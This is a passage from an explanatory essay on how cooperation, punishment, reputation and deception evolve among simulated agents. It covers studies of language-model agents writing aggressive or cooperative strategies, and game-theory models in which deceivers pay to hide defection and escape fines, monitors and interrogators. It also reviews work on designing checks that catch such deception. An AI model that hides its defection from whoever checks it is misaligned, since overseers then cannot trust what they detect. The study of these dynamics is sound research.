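
Mistakes are a problem for tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, its partner retaliates in the next round, the first player then retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until one of them makes another mistake. Meanwhile each earns an average of 1 per round instead of 2. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving each defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two-thirds in this example. Another strategy, called "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

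### Aggression among strategies written by language models

Retaliation, the starting mix of agents and mistakes all affected the outcome in the two studies that ran language models' strategies through a Moran process, which replaces one agent at a time. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round gave both players 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. Willis and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 100 runs per condition. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 500.

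Both studies used three prompts. One described the game directly, another disguised it as a story, and a third had the model criticise and rewrite its first strategy. The table shows how often all 12 agents ended up aggressive, averaged over every combination of model and prompt, with the range in brackets:

| Aggressive agents at the start | Moves flipped by accident | Expected if behaviour made no difference | 2025 study | 2026 study |
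|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | None | 33% | 13% (4–19%) | 13% (2–27%) |
| 4 of 12 | 10% | 33% | 23% (15–37%) | 29% (14–40%) |
| 8 of 12 | None | 67% | 46% (35–66%) | 42% (12–65%) |
| 8 of 12 | 10% | 67% | 57% (41–63%) | 65% (52–77%) |

Without accidental moves, aggression did worse than chance in every combination in both studies, because its victims retaliated. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned just over 1 per round against any type of opponent, while its cooperative strategies earned 3 with one another. Cooperation was the most common outcome of an even start in all but two of the 2026 combinations. In those two, the neutral attitude, which also mostly cooperates, narrowly beat it.

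Noise made aggressive takeovers more common in all 12 of the 2026 combinations from an even start. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can hide aggression. In a noiseless game, a partner that suddenly defects must be trying to exploit you, but in a noisy one it may have defected by mistake, so there is less reason to retaliate. Retaliation can also go wrong as it does for tit-for-tat. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies played one another, noise cut their payoffs from nearly 3 to about 2, which implies mutual defection in roughly half of all rounds.

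On average, though, noise did little more than remove aggression's disadvantage. The 2026 averages of 29 and 65 per cent are close to what chance would produce. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two combinations in which an aggressive majority did better than chance under noise, at 73 and 77 per cent. A third, at 70 per cent, was also above the 67 per cent expected by chance, but the difference is within sampling error.

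The 77 per cent figure comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the story prompt, where the starting mix mattered so much because each type of strategy out-earned the other when it was common enough. In noiseless games, cooperative strategies earned 2.57 against each other, and aggressive ones earned 1.80 against them. Against aggressive opponents, cooperative strategies earned 0.99 and aggressive ones 1.29. If we ignore the neutral strategies, cooperators needed about 28 per cent of the population to earn more than aggressors. Only a third of the agents were non-aggressive at the start, so the population began close to that threshold, and aggressive strategies took over in 65 per cent of runs even without noise.

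An "aggressive" population is not always hostile. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewriting the strategies raised the rate of aggressive takeover from 12 to 59 per cent in noiseless runs with an aggressive majority, and both papers warn that such self-criticism makes aggression more viable. But the rewriting also raised what two aggressive strategies earned against each other from 1.00 to 2.43 per round, not far below the payoff for full cooperation. Willis and colleagues attribute the similar improvement they saw in 2025 to aggressive strategies cooperating more, so rewriting seems to have helped these strategies spread partly by making them less aggressive.

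There is little sign that newer models produce aggressive populations more often. With the direct prompt and an even start, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became aggressive in 4 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 2 per cent. Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. In the 2026 study, each company's model also turned its own strategies into code, so a difference might reflect how the models code as well as how aggressive they tend to be. Each result also comes from 500 runs with a single set of 75 strategies, which can't show how much the result would change with a different set.

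### Learning what others have done

If agents rarely meet twice, a defector's partner rarely gets to retaliate, but other agents can if they know what happened, which is called indirect reciprocity. Suppose agents help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and they know a partner's record with probability *q*. A defector among them gets help only when its record is unknown, so it earns *b*(1 − *q*), while the others earn *b* − *c*. Defection fails to spread if *q* > *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, agents need to know more than a third of their partners' records.

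Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, derived this condition and simulated a simple version. Every agent starts life with an image score of zero, gains a point when it helps and loses one when it refuses. Each agent inherits a threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. In one run, 100 agents could see each other's scores and had an average of 2.5 interactions each per generation. After 166 generations, all of them helped anyone with a score of zero or more.

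About two interactions per lifetime were enough for cooperation, even though a defector then has only a one in four chance of refusing somebody first and needing help afterwards. Helpers also gave up little in this run, with *c* only a tenth of *b*.

When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation, cooperation was no longer permanent. Discriminating agents displace defectors, but once defectors are gone, agents that help everybody do just as well and can spread by chance. When these indiscriminate helpers become common enough, defectors return and exploit them until discriminating agents take over again. Cooperation is more robust when defectors try to invade more often, presumably because these invasions keep indiscriminate helpers rare.

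An indiscriminate helper is a second-order free rider, an agent that cooperates but leaves others to discipline defectors. Image scoring even favours it, because an agent that refuses to help a defector loses a point and may be refused help itself. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that selection on both individuals and groups led to a norm that fixes this. It judges donors as follows:

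| | Recipient has a good reputation | Recipient has a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor helps** | Good | Bad |
| **Donor refuses** | Bad | Good |

Under this norm, helping a defector damages the helper's reputation. Stern-judging is one of the "leading eight" norms, which, according to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, bring cooperation close to 100 per cent if everyone adopts them. But these norms require more information than image scoring. An observer has to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did, and if two observers disagree about the recipient, one will see a justified refusal to help as selfish.

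Zhou and colleagues got a related result with their language-model hunter-gatherers. Reciprocal agents did best in the scarce-food runs, where agents could see one another's moral types. When agents could not see the types, universal agents did best and survived in all four runs. Universal agents also did best when social interaction was very demanding, though they survived in only two of four runs. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that unconditional help is hard to misread, so universal agents quickly earn a reputation, while agents that help selectively may look selfish to those they refuse. Four runs per condition is very little evidence, but the explanation suggests that helping selectively is a disadvantage when agents have poor information about one another.

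### Paying to punish

In a group, an agent that stops paying into a shared pot to punish defectors hurts the contributors just as much. In Willis and colleagues' 2026 experiment with groups of up to 64, agents couldn't tell who had defected. Fines, by contrast, can target one agent. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) summarises the research on people as showing that contributions to public goods tend to start fairly high and then decline, and that costly punishment is one of the remedies researchers have studied.

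Suppose five players can each keep one unit or pay it into a pot, which the program triples and divides equally. A unit paid in returns 3/5, or 0.6, to the player who paid it, so contributing loses 0.4 whatever the others do. If defectors pay more than 0.4 in fines on average, contributing becomes the better choice. A fine of 1, for example, is enough if defectors are caught more than 40 per cent of the time.

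The threshold is 0.4 only if the program compares agents across many randomly formed groups. Within one group, everyone gets the same share of the pot, so a defector ends up one unit ahead of each contributor. If agents copy only their groupmates, the expected fine therefore has to exceed 1.

Fines also have to come from somewhere. Suppose three of the five players are punishers, which contribute and also spend 0.2 to fine each defector 0.5. One player contributes but doesn't punish, and one defects:

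| Player | Share of pot | Contribution | Cost of punishing | Fines paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 2.4 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Contributor that doesn't punish | 2.4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Defector | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.9 |

The fines make defecting worse than contributing, since the defector earns the least and would have earned 2 by contributing. But the second-order free rider earns the most, so its type spreads, and punishers and fines become rarer. Once a defector meets fewer than 0.8 punishers on average, its expected fine falls below 0.4 and it earns more than it would by contributing. Without defectors, punishers and other contributors earn the same, so punishers can still disappear by chance, as discriminating helpers can.

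One proposed remedy is to punish those who don't punish. Axelrod called this a metanorm, and the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled "moralists" that punish defectors, non-punishers and anyone who fails to punish non-punishers. If the three punishers in the table were moralists, the free rider would lose another 1.5 and earn −0.1, while each moralist would lose another 0.2 by punishing it and earn 1.0. But a lone moralist among three free riders and a defector would have to punish all four, and would earn 0.6 while the free riders earned 0.9. Moralists can therefore defend a norm once they are common, but have trouble spreading when they are rare.

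Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested Boyd and Richerson's strategies with eight language-model agents that split restaurant bills. Ordering the expensive meal counts as defection, because the others pay for most of it. After each meal, agents could punish one another, and later they could copy the strategy of an agent that had done better. The researchers report that punishment reinforced cooperation from various starting mixtures of strategies.

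This result is less informative than it sounds because no strategy kept defecting after punishment. The strategies were punishers, moralists, easy-going agents that always cooperate, and reluctant agents that defect until someone punishes them and then always cooperate. A single punishment permanently reformed a defector, so punishers avoided the repeated losses that normally drive them out.

Other remedies remove the personal cost of punishing. Refusing to help a defector, as in stern-judging, saves the donor *c*. A designer can also have the program impose the fines, as Cao and colleagues did in their model of a depletable resource. That solves the second-order problem inside the simulation, but it doesn't show whether agents would maintain such a system themselves.

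### An early experiment with both tools

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave then-current language models reputations and, in some runs, a way to punish each other. Twelve agents start with ten units each and play 12 rounds. In each round, half the agents are donors, each paired with a recipient that gets twice what the donor gives up. Agents are paired so that they can't repay a partner directly, but a donor sees what the recipient last gave, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on, up to three steps back. The six agents with the most resources survive, and six new ones write their own strategies after reading the survivors'. This continues for ten generations.

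Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by average final resources, which would reach 30,720 units if donors always gave everything. They ran each model five times. In the version with punishment, a donor could spend some of its resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's.

| Model | Resources over ten generations | Average change in donations per generation (best run) | Encounters with punishment | Effect of allowing punishment |
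|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose | +4.35% | 0.06% | Resources rose somewhat |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable change | +1.23% | 14.29% | Resources fell substantially |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

Punishment hurt Gemini's agents because they used it so often. Each unit spent on punishment destroys three in total, one of the punisher's and two of the recipient's. Claude's agents punished at a rate of 0.06 per cent, which works out to fewer than ten punishments in all five runs combined, so the fines themselves can hardly explain Claude's result. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them, which may have been enough to deter selfishness. But Claude's results also varied a lot between runs, so the difference between the five runs with the option to punish and the five without could be due to chance.

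Some of that variation looks like the result of a tipping point. In the main experiment, cooperation took off in the three Claude runs whose first generation gave an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent, and failed in the two that started at 44 and 47 per cent. Reputation also seems to have mattered. When donors could see only the recipient's own last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude's agents and not at all among Gemini's. Agents may have used the longer record to tell justified refusals from selfish ones, though it also contained more information about how generous the population was.

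It's unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that their design can't rule out this bias in writing new strategies as the cause of the trend. The experiment is evidence that three models from 2024 behaved differently under the same rules, but it is weaker evidence that reputation or punishment caused cooperation to evolve.

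### Rules that evolved and rules that agents voted for

Agents can also follow a shared set of rules about punishment. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of writing them, using six agents that all ran on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In one condition, the agents proposed rules and voted on them every ten turns. In the other, an evolutionary search used a language model to write and revise sets of rules, scored each set by simulating a society that followed it, and kept the better ones. A control group had no rules.

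In one public goods game, each player gets ten tokens per round and the program multiplies the pot by 1.5. A player can also spend a token to take three from another player. The evolved rules were short and required agents to contribute all ten tokens, announce this every round, and spend one token punishing anyone who had contributed less. These rules scored 0.472 on average, compared with 0.376 for rules agents had voted for and 0.336 for no rules.

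None of the 30 deliberation runs, ten in each of three environments, produced a rule telling agents to punish one another at their own expense. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. That conclusion seems too strong, because 29 of the 30 runs adopted penalties, such as a cut in the offender's share. The agents assumed the system would enforce them, but it didn't. The count of 30 also overstates the evidence, since only the public goods game had an explicit punishment action. The trading game had nothing comparable, and the third environment, a grid where agents gathered resources, had only attacks and theft.

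Punishment also seems unlikely to explain why the evolved rules did better. The score subtracts points for tokens spent on punishment, and that penalty was zero in every public goods run, so the agents never punished each other. The threat of punishment may have kept contributions high, but a plain instruction to contribute ten tokens might have worked just as well. Running the game again without the punishment rule would test this.

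Second-order free riding couldn't undermine the evolved rules because the search selected whole sets of rules by how well the group did, and every agent received the same set. An agent that ignored the instruction to punish might save a token, but it couldn't pass that behavior on. This is group selection applied to rules, and its success doesn't show that punishers would survive if agents competed individually.

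### Fines and regrowth in a shared fishery

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* lets punishment compete with other behaviour. In its simpler simulations, ten rule-based agents fish from a stock that grows back between rounds. Each agent inherits a level of fishing effort, a tendency to inspect others and a preferred catch limit. The median of these limits becomes the group's norm. An agent that inspects a randomly chosen peer and finds it over the limit may pay to fine it. Agents copy those with higher payoffs, and any agent whose wealth drops below zero starves.

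The researchers varied the size of the fine and the rate of regrowth, with 100 runs for each combination. Larger fines generally helped populations last longer when regrowth was between 0.25 and 0.75, although the relationship wasn't linear. It makes sense that fines helped most at moderate rates, because a fine can't save a stock that barely recovers and isn't needed for one that recovers almost at once. Large fines may also directly cause some collapses, because a fine can push an agent below zero and the researchers counted a population as collapsed as soon as one agent starved.

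When the researchers switched punishment off after round 15, cooperation collapsed and the agents depleted the stock faster. Cooperation had depended on the fines, and the agents hadn't evolved a lasting habit of restraint.

The study then replaced the rule-based agents with language models, which judged offences in their own words. All of these societies could punish, so the results don't show what punishment contributed. A norm can also be too strict. When fish were plentiful, smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. Agreeing on a norm helped societies last longer than copying successful peers did. Averaged over three models, societies lasted 27.1 rounds when agents voted on a norm but couldn't see how their peers had done, 17.6 when they could see this but couldn't vote, and 16.2 when they could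 do neither.

### When punishment backfires

Punishment can enforce the wrong behaviour as effectively as the right one. Niranjani and colleagues kept the rules that had evolved for a multiplier of 1.5 and changed the multiplier:

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules agents voted for | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

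With a multiplier of 0.75, every ten tokens paid into the pot become 7.5, so contributing makes the group poorer. Agents with the evolved rules kept contributing and did worst. The agents that voted could see the new multiplier and wrote rules that suited it better. A designer who sets a punishment rule in advance should therefore test it under payoffs other than the ones that produced it.

Agents can also fine cooperators, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Most of these designs allow it because any agent can fine any other. A defector might do it in revenge or to hold back a competitor. In the five-player example, if contributors expect to lose 0.3 to such fines, fines on defectors must exceed 0.7 instead of 0.4 for contributing to give the higher payoff.

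Some copying rules make antisocial punishment profitable. In Niranjani and colleagues' game, an overseer removes the poorest player every ten rounds. A player one token behind its nearest rival can spend a token to make that rival lose three, finish one token ahead and survive, even if the rival has been generous. Generous players are also the most likely to be near the bottom, because they have given away the most. The agents in this experiment never punished this way, but a population under selection might start to.

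Mistaken fines have a similar effect. If a fine of size *F* falls on defectors with probability *d* and on contributors with probability *e*, contributing to the five-player pot earns more than defecting only if (*d* − *e*)*F* > 0.4. When observers can't tell contributors from defectors, *d* and *e* are equal, so no fine of any size can make contributing the better choice.

A subtler failure occurs when agents are fined only if their defection is detected. Suppose that defecting saves an agent 0.4 compared with contributing, and that open defectors are caught 80 per cent of the time. An agent can give up 0.1 of its payoff to hide its defection, which reduces its chance of being caught to 10 per cent. With a fine of 1, an open defector loses 0.8 on average and ends up 0.4 worse off than a contributor. A hidden defector loses 0.1 to concealment and an average of 0.1 to fines, so it ends up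 0.2 better off than a contributor. Any fine between 0.5 and 3 makes open defection unprofitable but leaves hidden defection profitable.

Selection would then replace open defectors with hidden ones. The number of detected offences would fall, and an experimenter who counted only those would conclude that the fine had worked. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by measuring contributions from the simulation's records, not from what the agents observe. Reputation has the same weakness. An agent that only looks helpful can receive help without giving any, so *q* has to be the chance of knowing what a partner really did.

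## Letting competitors signal

An agent can hide its defection only if it can influence what others perceive. A designer makes this possible by giving agents a channel, such as a light, a message or a report about past behaviour. The same channel can also help agents find food and partners, which deceivers exploit.

### When listening pays

Suppose a robot gains 3 points by following a flash that marks food and loses 1 point by following a flash that doesn't. If a share *h* of flashes are honest, following them earns 3*h* − (1 − *h*) on average, which is positive when *h* is more than a quarter. False flashes can therefore outnumber honest ones by almost three to one before robots do better by ignoring them. If false flashes instead lead to poison and lose the robot 9 points, more than three-quarters of flashes must be honest for following them to be worthwhile. A population can sustain a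 lot of deception when being fooled does little harm, but deceivers reduce their own success as they become common.

The sender's incentive to mislead depends on how far its interests conflict with the receiver's. Misleading a clone doesn't help a robot spread its genome, but misleading a competitor leaves it more room at the food. Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, modelled senders who can lie and receivers who can disbelieve them. When lies helped the sender and harmed the receiver, most senders ended up lying and most receivers disbelieved them, in proportions that depended on the payoffs.

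### How a signal gets started

A signal and a response to it are each useless without the other. *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (Blythe and Scott-Phillips, 2014) studied how a population gets past this problem. Its agents live on a grid with inexhaustible food, and each has a light. Four inherited settings control how readily an agent moves, whether it heads for lights, how readily it uses its own light, and whether it does so at food. When all four started at zero, communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although it would have helped every agent.

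Communication did emerge when the researchers supplied half of the system in advance. It emerged more often if agents already lit up at food than if they already approached lights, because moving around helps an agent find food even if nobody signals, while switching on a light achieves nothing until another agent responds. When the researchers cancelled out this advantage of moving, the two starting points gave similar results.

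Agents in this model see only the lights of agents with identical settings, so a liar can't exploit agents with different settings. The model therefore shows how signals begin among agents with no reason to lie. Competing robots can start from the same incomplete signalling system, a light that happens to mark food, but they then have a reason to make the light unreliable.

### Robots that went dark near food

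Mitri and colleagues studied unrelated robots under individual selection, the combination that had made lights misleading in Floreano and colleagues' experiment. Only eight of the ten robots in a group could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to food helped its competitors. The researchers again ran 20 populations for 500 generations each.

At first the robots flashed at random, and blue light became an accidental cue as they gathered at the food.

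To measure how useful the cue was, the researchers divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded which quarter contained the food. Their index runs from 0, when blue light gives no clue to the food's direction, to 1, when it gives a perfect one. The index peaked at about 0.12, roughly the value it would have if the food were in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and equally likely to be in any of the other three the rest of the time. By chance, the food would be in the brightest quarter 25 per cent of the time.

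| Generation | What changed |
|---|---|
| 16 | Information in the light peaks |
| 22 | Information is lower from here on than in a comparison where robots had to flash at random |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light stops rising |
| 46 | The steep fall in information ends |
| 52 | Robots are much less likely from here on to light up near food than near poison |

For about 20 generations, robots became more attracted to the light while it became less informative, because they were still adapting to the earlier signal. A deceiver could exploit a similar delay even in a population that would eventually learn to ignore its signals.

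The robots never all stopped lighting up near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up there, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Their responses to blue light also varied. While 32.6 per cent tended to move away from it, 36.1 per cent were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. In tests with a stationary lit robot, approaches outnumbered retreats by about 6 in every 100 trials after generation 36. The figure was about 20 in 100 for robots that had evolved with random flashing.

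Selection for concealment weakens as concealment spreads. Lighting up at the food harms the sender only if other robots follow the light and crowd it out. Once most robots stop lighting up there, the light is a poor guide to food, so few robots follow it and those that still light up lose little. Mutation keeps producing robots that light up, and eventually selection removes them no faster than they appear.

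The direct evidence for this explanation is only moderate. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to light, as the explanation predicts, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

Mitri and colleagues also tested whether frequent mutation was keeping the light informative. Halfway through a further set of runs, they made mutation 100 times rarer. Robots near food then lit up 8 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent, but the light was as informative as before. With fewer harmful mutations, robots had become better foragers and gathered more densely at the food, so their combined light still revealed its location even though each robot flashed less.

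### Whether going dark is deception

Blue light still indicated food on average, but an individual robot that goes dark at food and flashes elsewhere can deceive the few robots that approach it.

Researchers could also test whether the absence of blue light misleads robots, by showing them the red light of a food source with no blue light near it. If they approached it less readily than robots that had evolved without blue lights, they would be treating the absence of blue light as a cue.

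*Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, asks whether a signal is still deceptive once receivers have adapted to it. Its example is a predator that copies its prey's mating flash. If mates and predators eventually send the flash equally often, it no longer indicates one more than the other, and a well-adapted animal that sees it doesn't draw a false conclusion. By the functional definition, the flash is still deceptive as long as the predator eats animals that came looking for a mate. The animals may be right to take the risk, but each one that gets eaten has still responded as if the predator were a mate. If they stopped coming, the flash would no longer benefit the predator and would no longer count as deception.

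### How reciprocity rewards hidden defection

Conflict over food is one source of deception, and cooperation can be another. Reciprocity works by refusing help to defectors, which gives defectors a reason to look like cooperators. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled this with three strategies in a well-mixed population:

- Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators, but help open defectors by mistake a fraction *s* of the time.
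- Open defectors never help and don't hide it.
- Tactical deceivers never help either, but pay *d* to conceal this, and the concealment works with probability *q*.

With *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, conditional cooperators earn 1 per round from one another. A lone open defector among them earns only 0.3, so it can't spread. A lone deceiver receives help whenever its concealment works, which happens with probability *q*, and by mistake in a fifth of the remaining cases. If *q* is 0.8, it receives help 84 per cent of the time and earns 1.26 − *d*, so it spreads if *d*, the payoff it gives up to hide, is less than 0.26. If *q* is 0.5, it earns 0.9 − *d* and can't spread even if *d* is 0.

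If *q* is fixed, deceivers never last in this model, because their success eventually eliminates the cooperators they exploit. Once everyone is a deceiver, each still loses *d* by deceiving but has no cooperators left to fool. Open defectors avoid that loss, so they replace the deceivers, leaving neither cooperation nor deception.

Deceivers can persist if deception works less well as it becomes more common, perhaps because cooperators get more practice at spotting it. McNally and Jackson represent this by setting *q* to one minus the deceivers' share of the population. With the same payoffs and *d* = 0.2, the population settles at about 68 per cent conditional cooperators and 32 per cent deceivers. Both types then earn 0.56 per round, a little over half of what cooperators earn without deceivers. An open defector would earn 0.20.

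The model implies that species with more kinds of cooperation should also have more deception. McNally and Jackson tested this with 24 primate species. They gave a species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. They compared these scores with the number of reports of tactical deception, by which they mean ordinary behaviour used in a way likely to mislead another animal.

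The researchers found more reports of deception in more cooperative species, even after accounting for brain structure, evolutionary relationships and the number of papers on each species. The relationship held for free-ranging animals alone (*p* = 0.010) and with captive animals included (*p* = 0.005).

The primate comparison is suggestive, but McNally and Jackson acknowledge that almost all the reports of deception are anecdotes and that observers may be biased. The comparison also can't show whether cooperation or deception came first. Animals that interact in more complicated ways may have more opportunities to do both. The model's evidence that reciprocity can reward deception is therefore stronger than the primate evidence that it has done so.

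### Crowding at the resource

A designer can reduce the conflict behind concealment by making food less crowded. Mitri and colleagues didn't vary how many robots could feed at once, so their experiment can't show how much this would help. Reggia and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they varied the number and size of food sites on their grid. In the runs below there were no predators, selection depended only on survival, and the total amount of food was about the same:

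| Food sites | Food per site | Agents that signalled about food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 units | About half |
| 4 to 16 | 100 to 400 units | Nearly all |
| 40 or more | 40 units or less | Well under half |

When all the food was in a single pile, half the population signalled, which is what mutation alone would produce. Many small piles favoured silence, because an agent that announced its pile had to share it with competitors and could easily find another by keeping quiet. Food signals did best when piles were hard to find but large enough to share. A designer can therefore encourage them by putting the same food into fewer, larger piles.

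Signalling also depends on who receives the signals. With eight food sites of only ten units each, 32 per cent of agents signalled when parents and birthplaces were chosen at random, compared with 89 per cent when parents were neighbours and offspring appeared near them. Food signals drew signallers together, so local mating more often paired them with each other.

Whether agents evolved alarm calls depended heavily on how the program chose parents. When survival alone mattered, 95 per cent of agents evolved to signal about predators, compared with only 4 per cent when the program picked the two best-fed of ten candidates. In the survival runs, signallers were killed less often than silent agents but starved more often because they spent more time fleeing, and their total death rate was only about 4 per cent lower. That small advantage was enough to spread the alarm call when only survival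 mattered, but not when the program chose parents by their food reserves, which were smaller in signallers.

In this design, a single gene controls both sending a signal and responding to it. Agents can't respond to signals without also sending them, and they can't send false ones. The results therefore show when food supply makes agents share information or keep quiet, but not when it makes them lie.

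### The cost of signalling

Many biologists have explained honest signals by their cost. Amotz Zahavi proposed this explanation, now known as the Handicap Principle, in 1975. A peacock's train, for example, would be a reliable sign of quality because only a high-quality male can bear the burden. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes how the idea remained contested until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm it. But Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that the idea is wrong. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) attribute honesty to the trade-offs that senders face.

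A penalty that is the same for every sender doesn't separate honest signals from dishonest ones, so the designer has to penalize false signals more than true ones. Suppose that any agent gains 2 points if others believe it is strong. If every agent loses 1 point by sending the signal, weak agents will send it too. If every agent loses 3 points, none will send it. If weak agents lose 3 points and strong agents lose 1, only strong agents will send it, so the signal is honest. It would be just as honest if strong agents lost nothing.

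McNally and Jackson's model shows how much this can help, because *d* applies only to deceivers. In the example above, raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the deceivers' share from 32 to 9 per cent.

On a network, a larger deduction from deceivers' payoffs can have the opposite effect. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, put similar strategies on a square grid, where agents play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours and imitate those who do better. Conditional cooperators recognise open defectors with probability *p* but never recognise deceivers, who lose γ from their payoff to disguise themselves.

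If *p* is 1 and the cost of disguise is low, the three strategies displace one another in a cycle on the grid. Cooperators displace open defectors, which can't fool them. Deceivers displace cooperators, and open defectors displace deceivers because they avoid the cost of disguise. Raising that cost at first increased the deceivers' share, probably because deceivers took territory from cooperators more slowly, which left more cooperators to drive out open defectors, the deceivers' main rivals. Once the open defectors were gone, further increases in cost reduced deception. In the milder of the two dilemmas that Szolnoki and Perc studied, no deceivers survived above a cost of about 0.4.

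Reducing deceivers' payoffs slightly may therefore backfire in a population with this kind of cycle. Szolnoki and Perc found similar behaviour in their model with other imitation rules and on random networks, but the result depends on the assumption that disguises always work.

### Checking by receivers

In the same model, better detection helps little if it catches the wrong agents. At a disguise cost of 0.2, raising *p* eventually reduced the number of open defectors, but deceivers replaced them and the share of cooperators hardly changed. Fines for detected offences had a similar effect in the earlier example, replacing open defectors with hidden ones. Receivers therefore have to check agents that appear to be cooperating.

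Checking takes effort, so it creates its own free-rider problem. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, compared several ways of organising it. Their population of 100 agents plays a public goods game in groups of five, where the program triples contributions. Agents can also opt out for a small fixed payoff. Peer-punishers pay for each defector they punish, while pool-punishers pay a fixed amount in advance. Deceivers don't contribute and escape both kinds of punishment, but interrogators can expose them. Every simulation started with defectors only, and agents imitated more successful ones either strongly or as strongly as possible. The table shows the final share of all strategies that contribute:

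| Strategies available besides cooperating, defecting and opting out | Strong imitation | Strongest imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of punisher, no deceivers | 99% | 99% |
| Both kinds of punisher, and deceivers | 19% | 20% |
| Deceivers, pool-punishers and separate interrogators | 19% | 19% |
| Deceivers, peer-punishers and separate interrogators | 20% | 20% |
| Deceivers, and agents that both interrogate and pool-punish | 14% | 13% |
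| Deceivers, and agents that both interrogate and peer-punish | 28% | 77% |

The model's assumptions all but guarantee that deceivers can invade, which makes the collapse in the second row less surprising. Agents are more trusting when there are fewer open defectors, so they are easier to deceive. Once peer-punishers have eliminated the open defectors, deceiving no longer lowers an agent's payoff, and a deceiver earns more than a punisher by not contributing.

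When some agents only interrogate and others only punish, the interrogators let open defectors go unpunished, and the punishers do the same for deceivers. Agents that do both jobs punish both kinds of cheater, but those that use pool punishment lose some payoff even when nobody is cheating. Those that use peer punishment lose nothing once everyone else is like them, which helps explain why only they restored cooperation.

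Even then, the result depended on the strongest imitation and varied a lot between runs. It also did not hold against very skilled deceivers, who are harder to catch in the model. An arrangement that works against clumsy liars may fail as they improve, so a designer should test it against the most skilled deceivers that could plausibly evolve.

Another option is to reward agents for catching false signals. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes a contest in which the winner takes resources from the loser, and takes extra if the loser's signal was false. Agents can exaggerate their strength to scare off rivals or understate it to lure them into a fight. The winner gains by punishing either kind of lie, so punishment doesn't require self-sacrifice.

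A designer might instead add agents that always tell the truth, but this can make matters worse. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, studied a game between deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators, who tell the truth and also pay to verify what others say. Each payoff is one agent's advantage over the other, so whatever one gains the other loses:

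| Meeting | Winner | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver and truth-teller | Deceiver | 0.10 |
| Truth-teller and investigator | Truth-teller | 0.25 |
| Investigator and deceiver | Investigator | 0.15 |

These figures apply when deceiving reduces a deceiver's payoff by 0.4, and they produce another cycle. If the reduction were less than 0.25, deceivers would beat both other strategies, and if it were more than 0.5, they would lose to both.

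Song and colleagues then made some agents permanent truth-tellers or investigators and let the others imitate more successful agents. Permanent truth-tellers increased deception among the others because they never learned or disappeared, so deceivers could keep exploiting them. Permanent investigators increased truth-telling because they suppressed deceivers, and truth-tellers benefited without giving up any payoff to verify anything.

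Each effect was strongest at a particular number of permanent agents. Above that number, some of the other strategies died out and the cycle stopped.

Investigators in this model never make mistakes, so it probably overstates how effective they are. Agents in the model can also gain only at others' expense. Song and colleagues cite earlier work by Sarkadi and Lewis in which deception was stable only when agents cared about outdoing others, not when they cared only about their own payoffs. A designer may therefore be able to reduce deception by scoring agents on what they earn instead of how they rank.

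### The shape of the network

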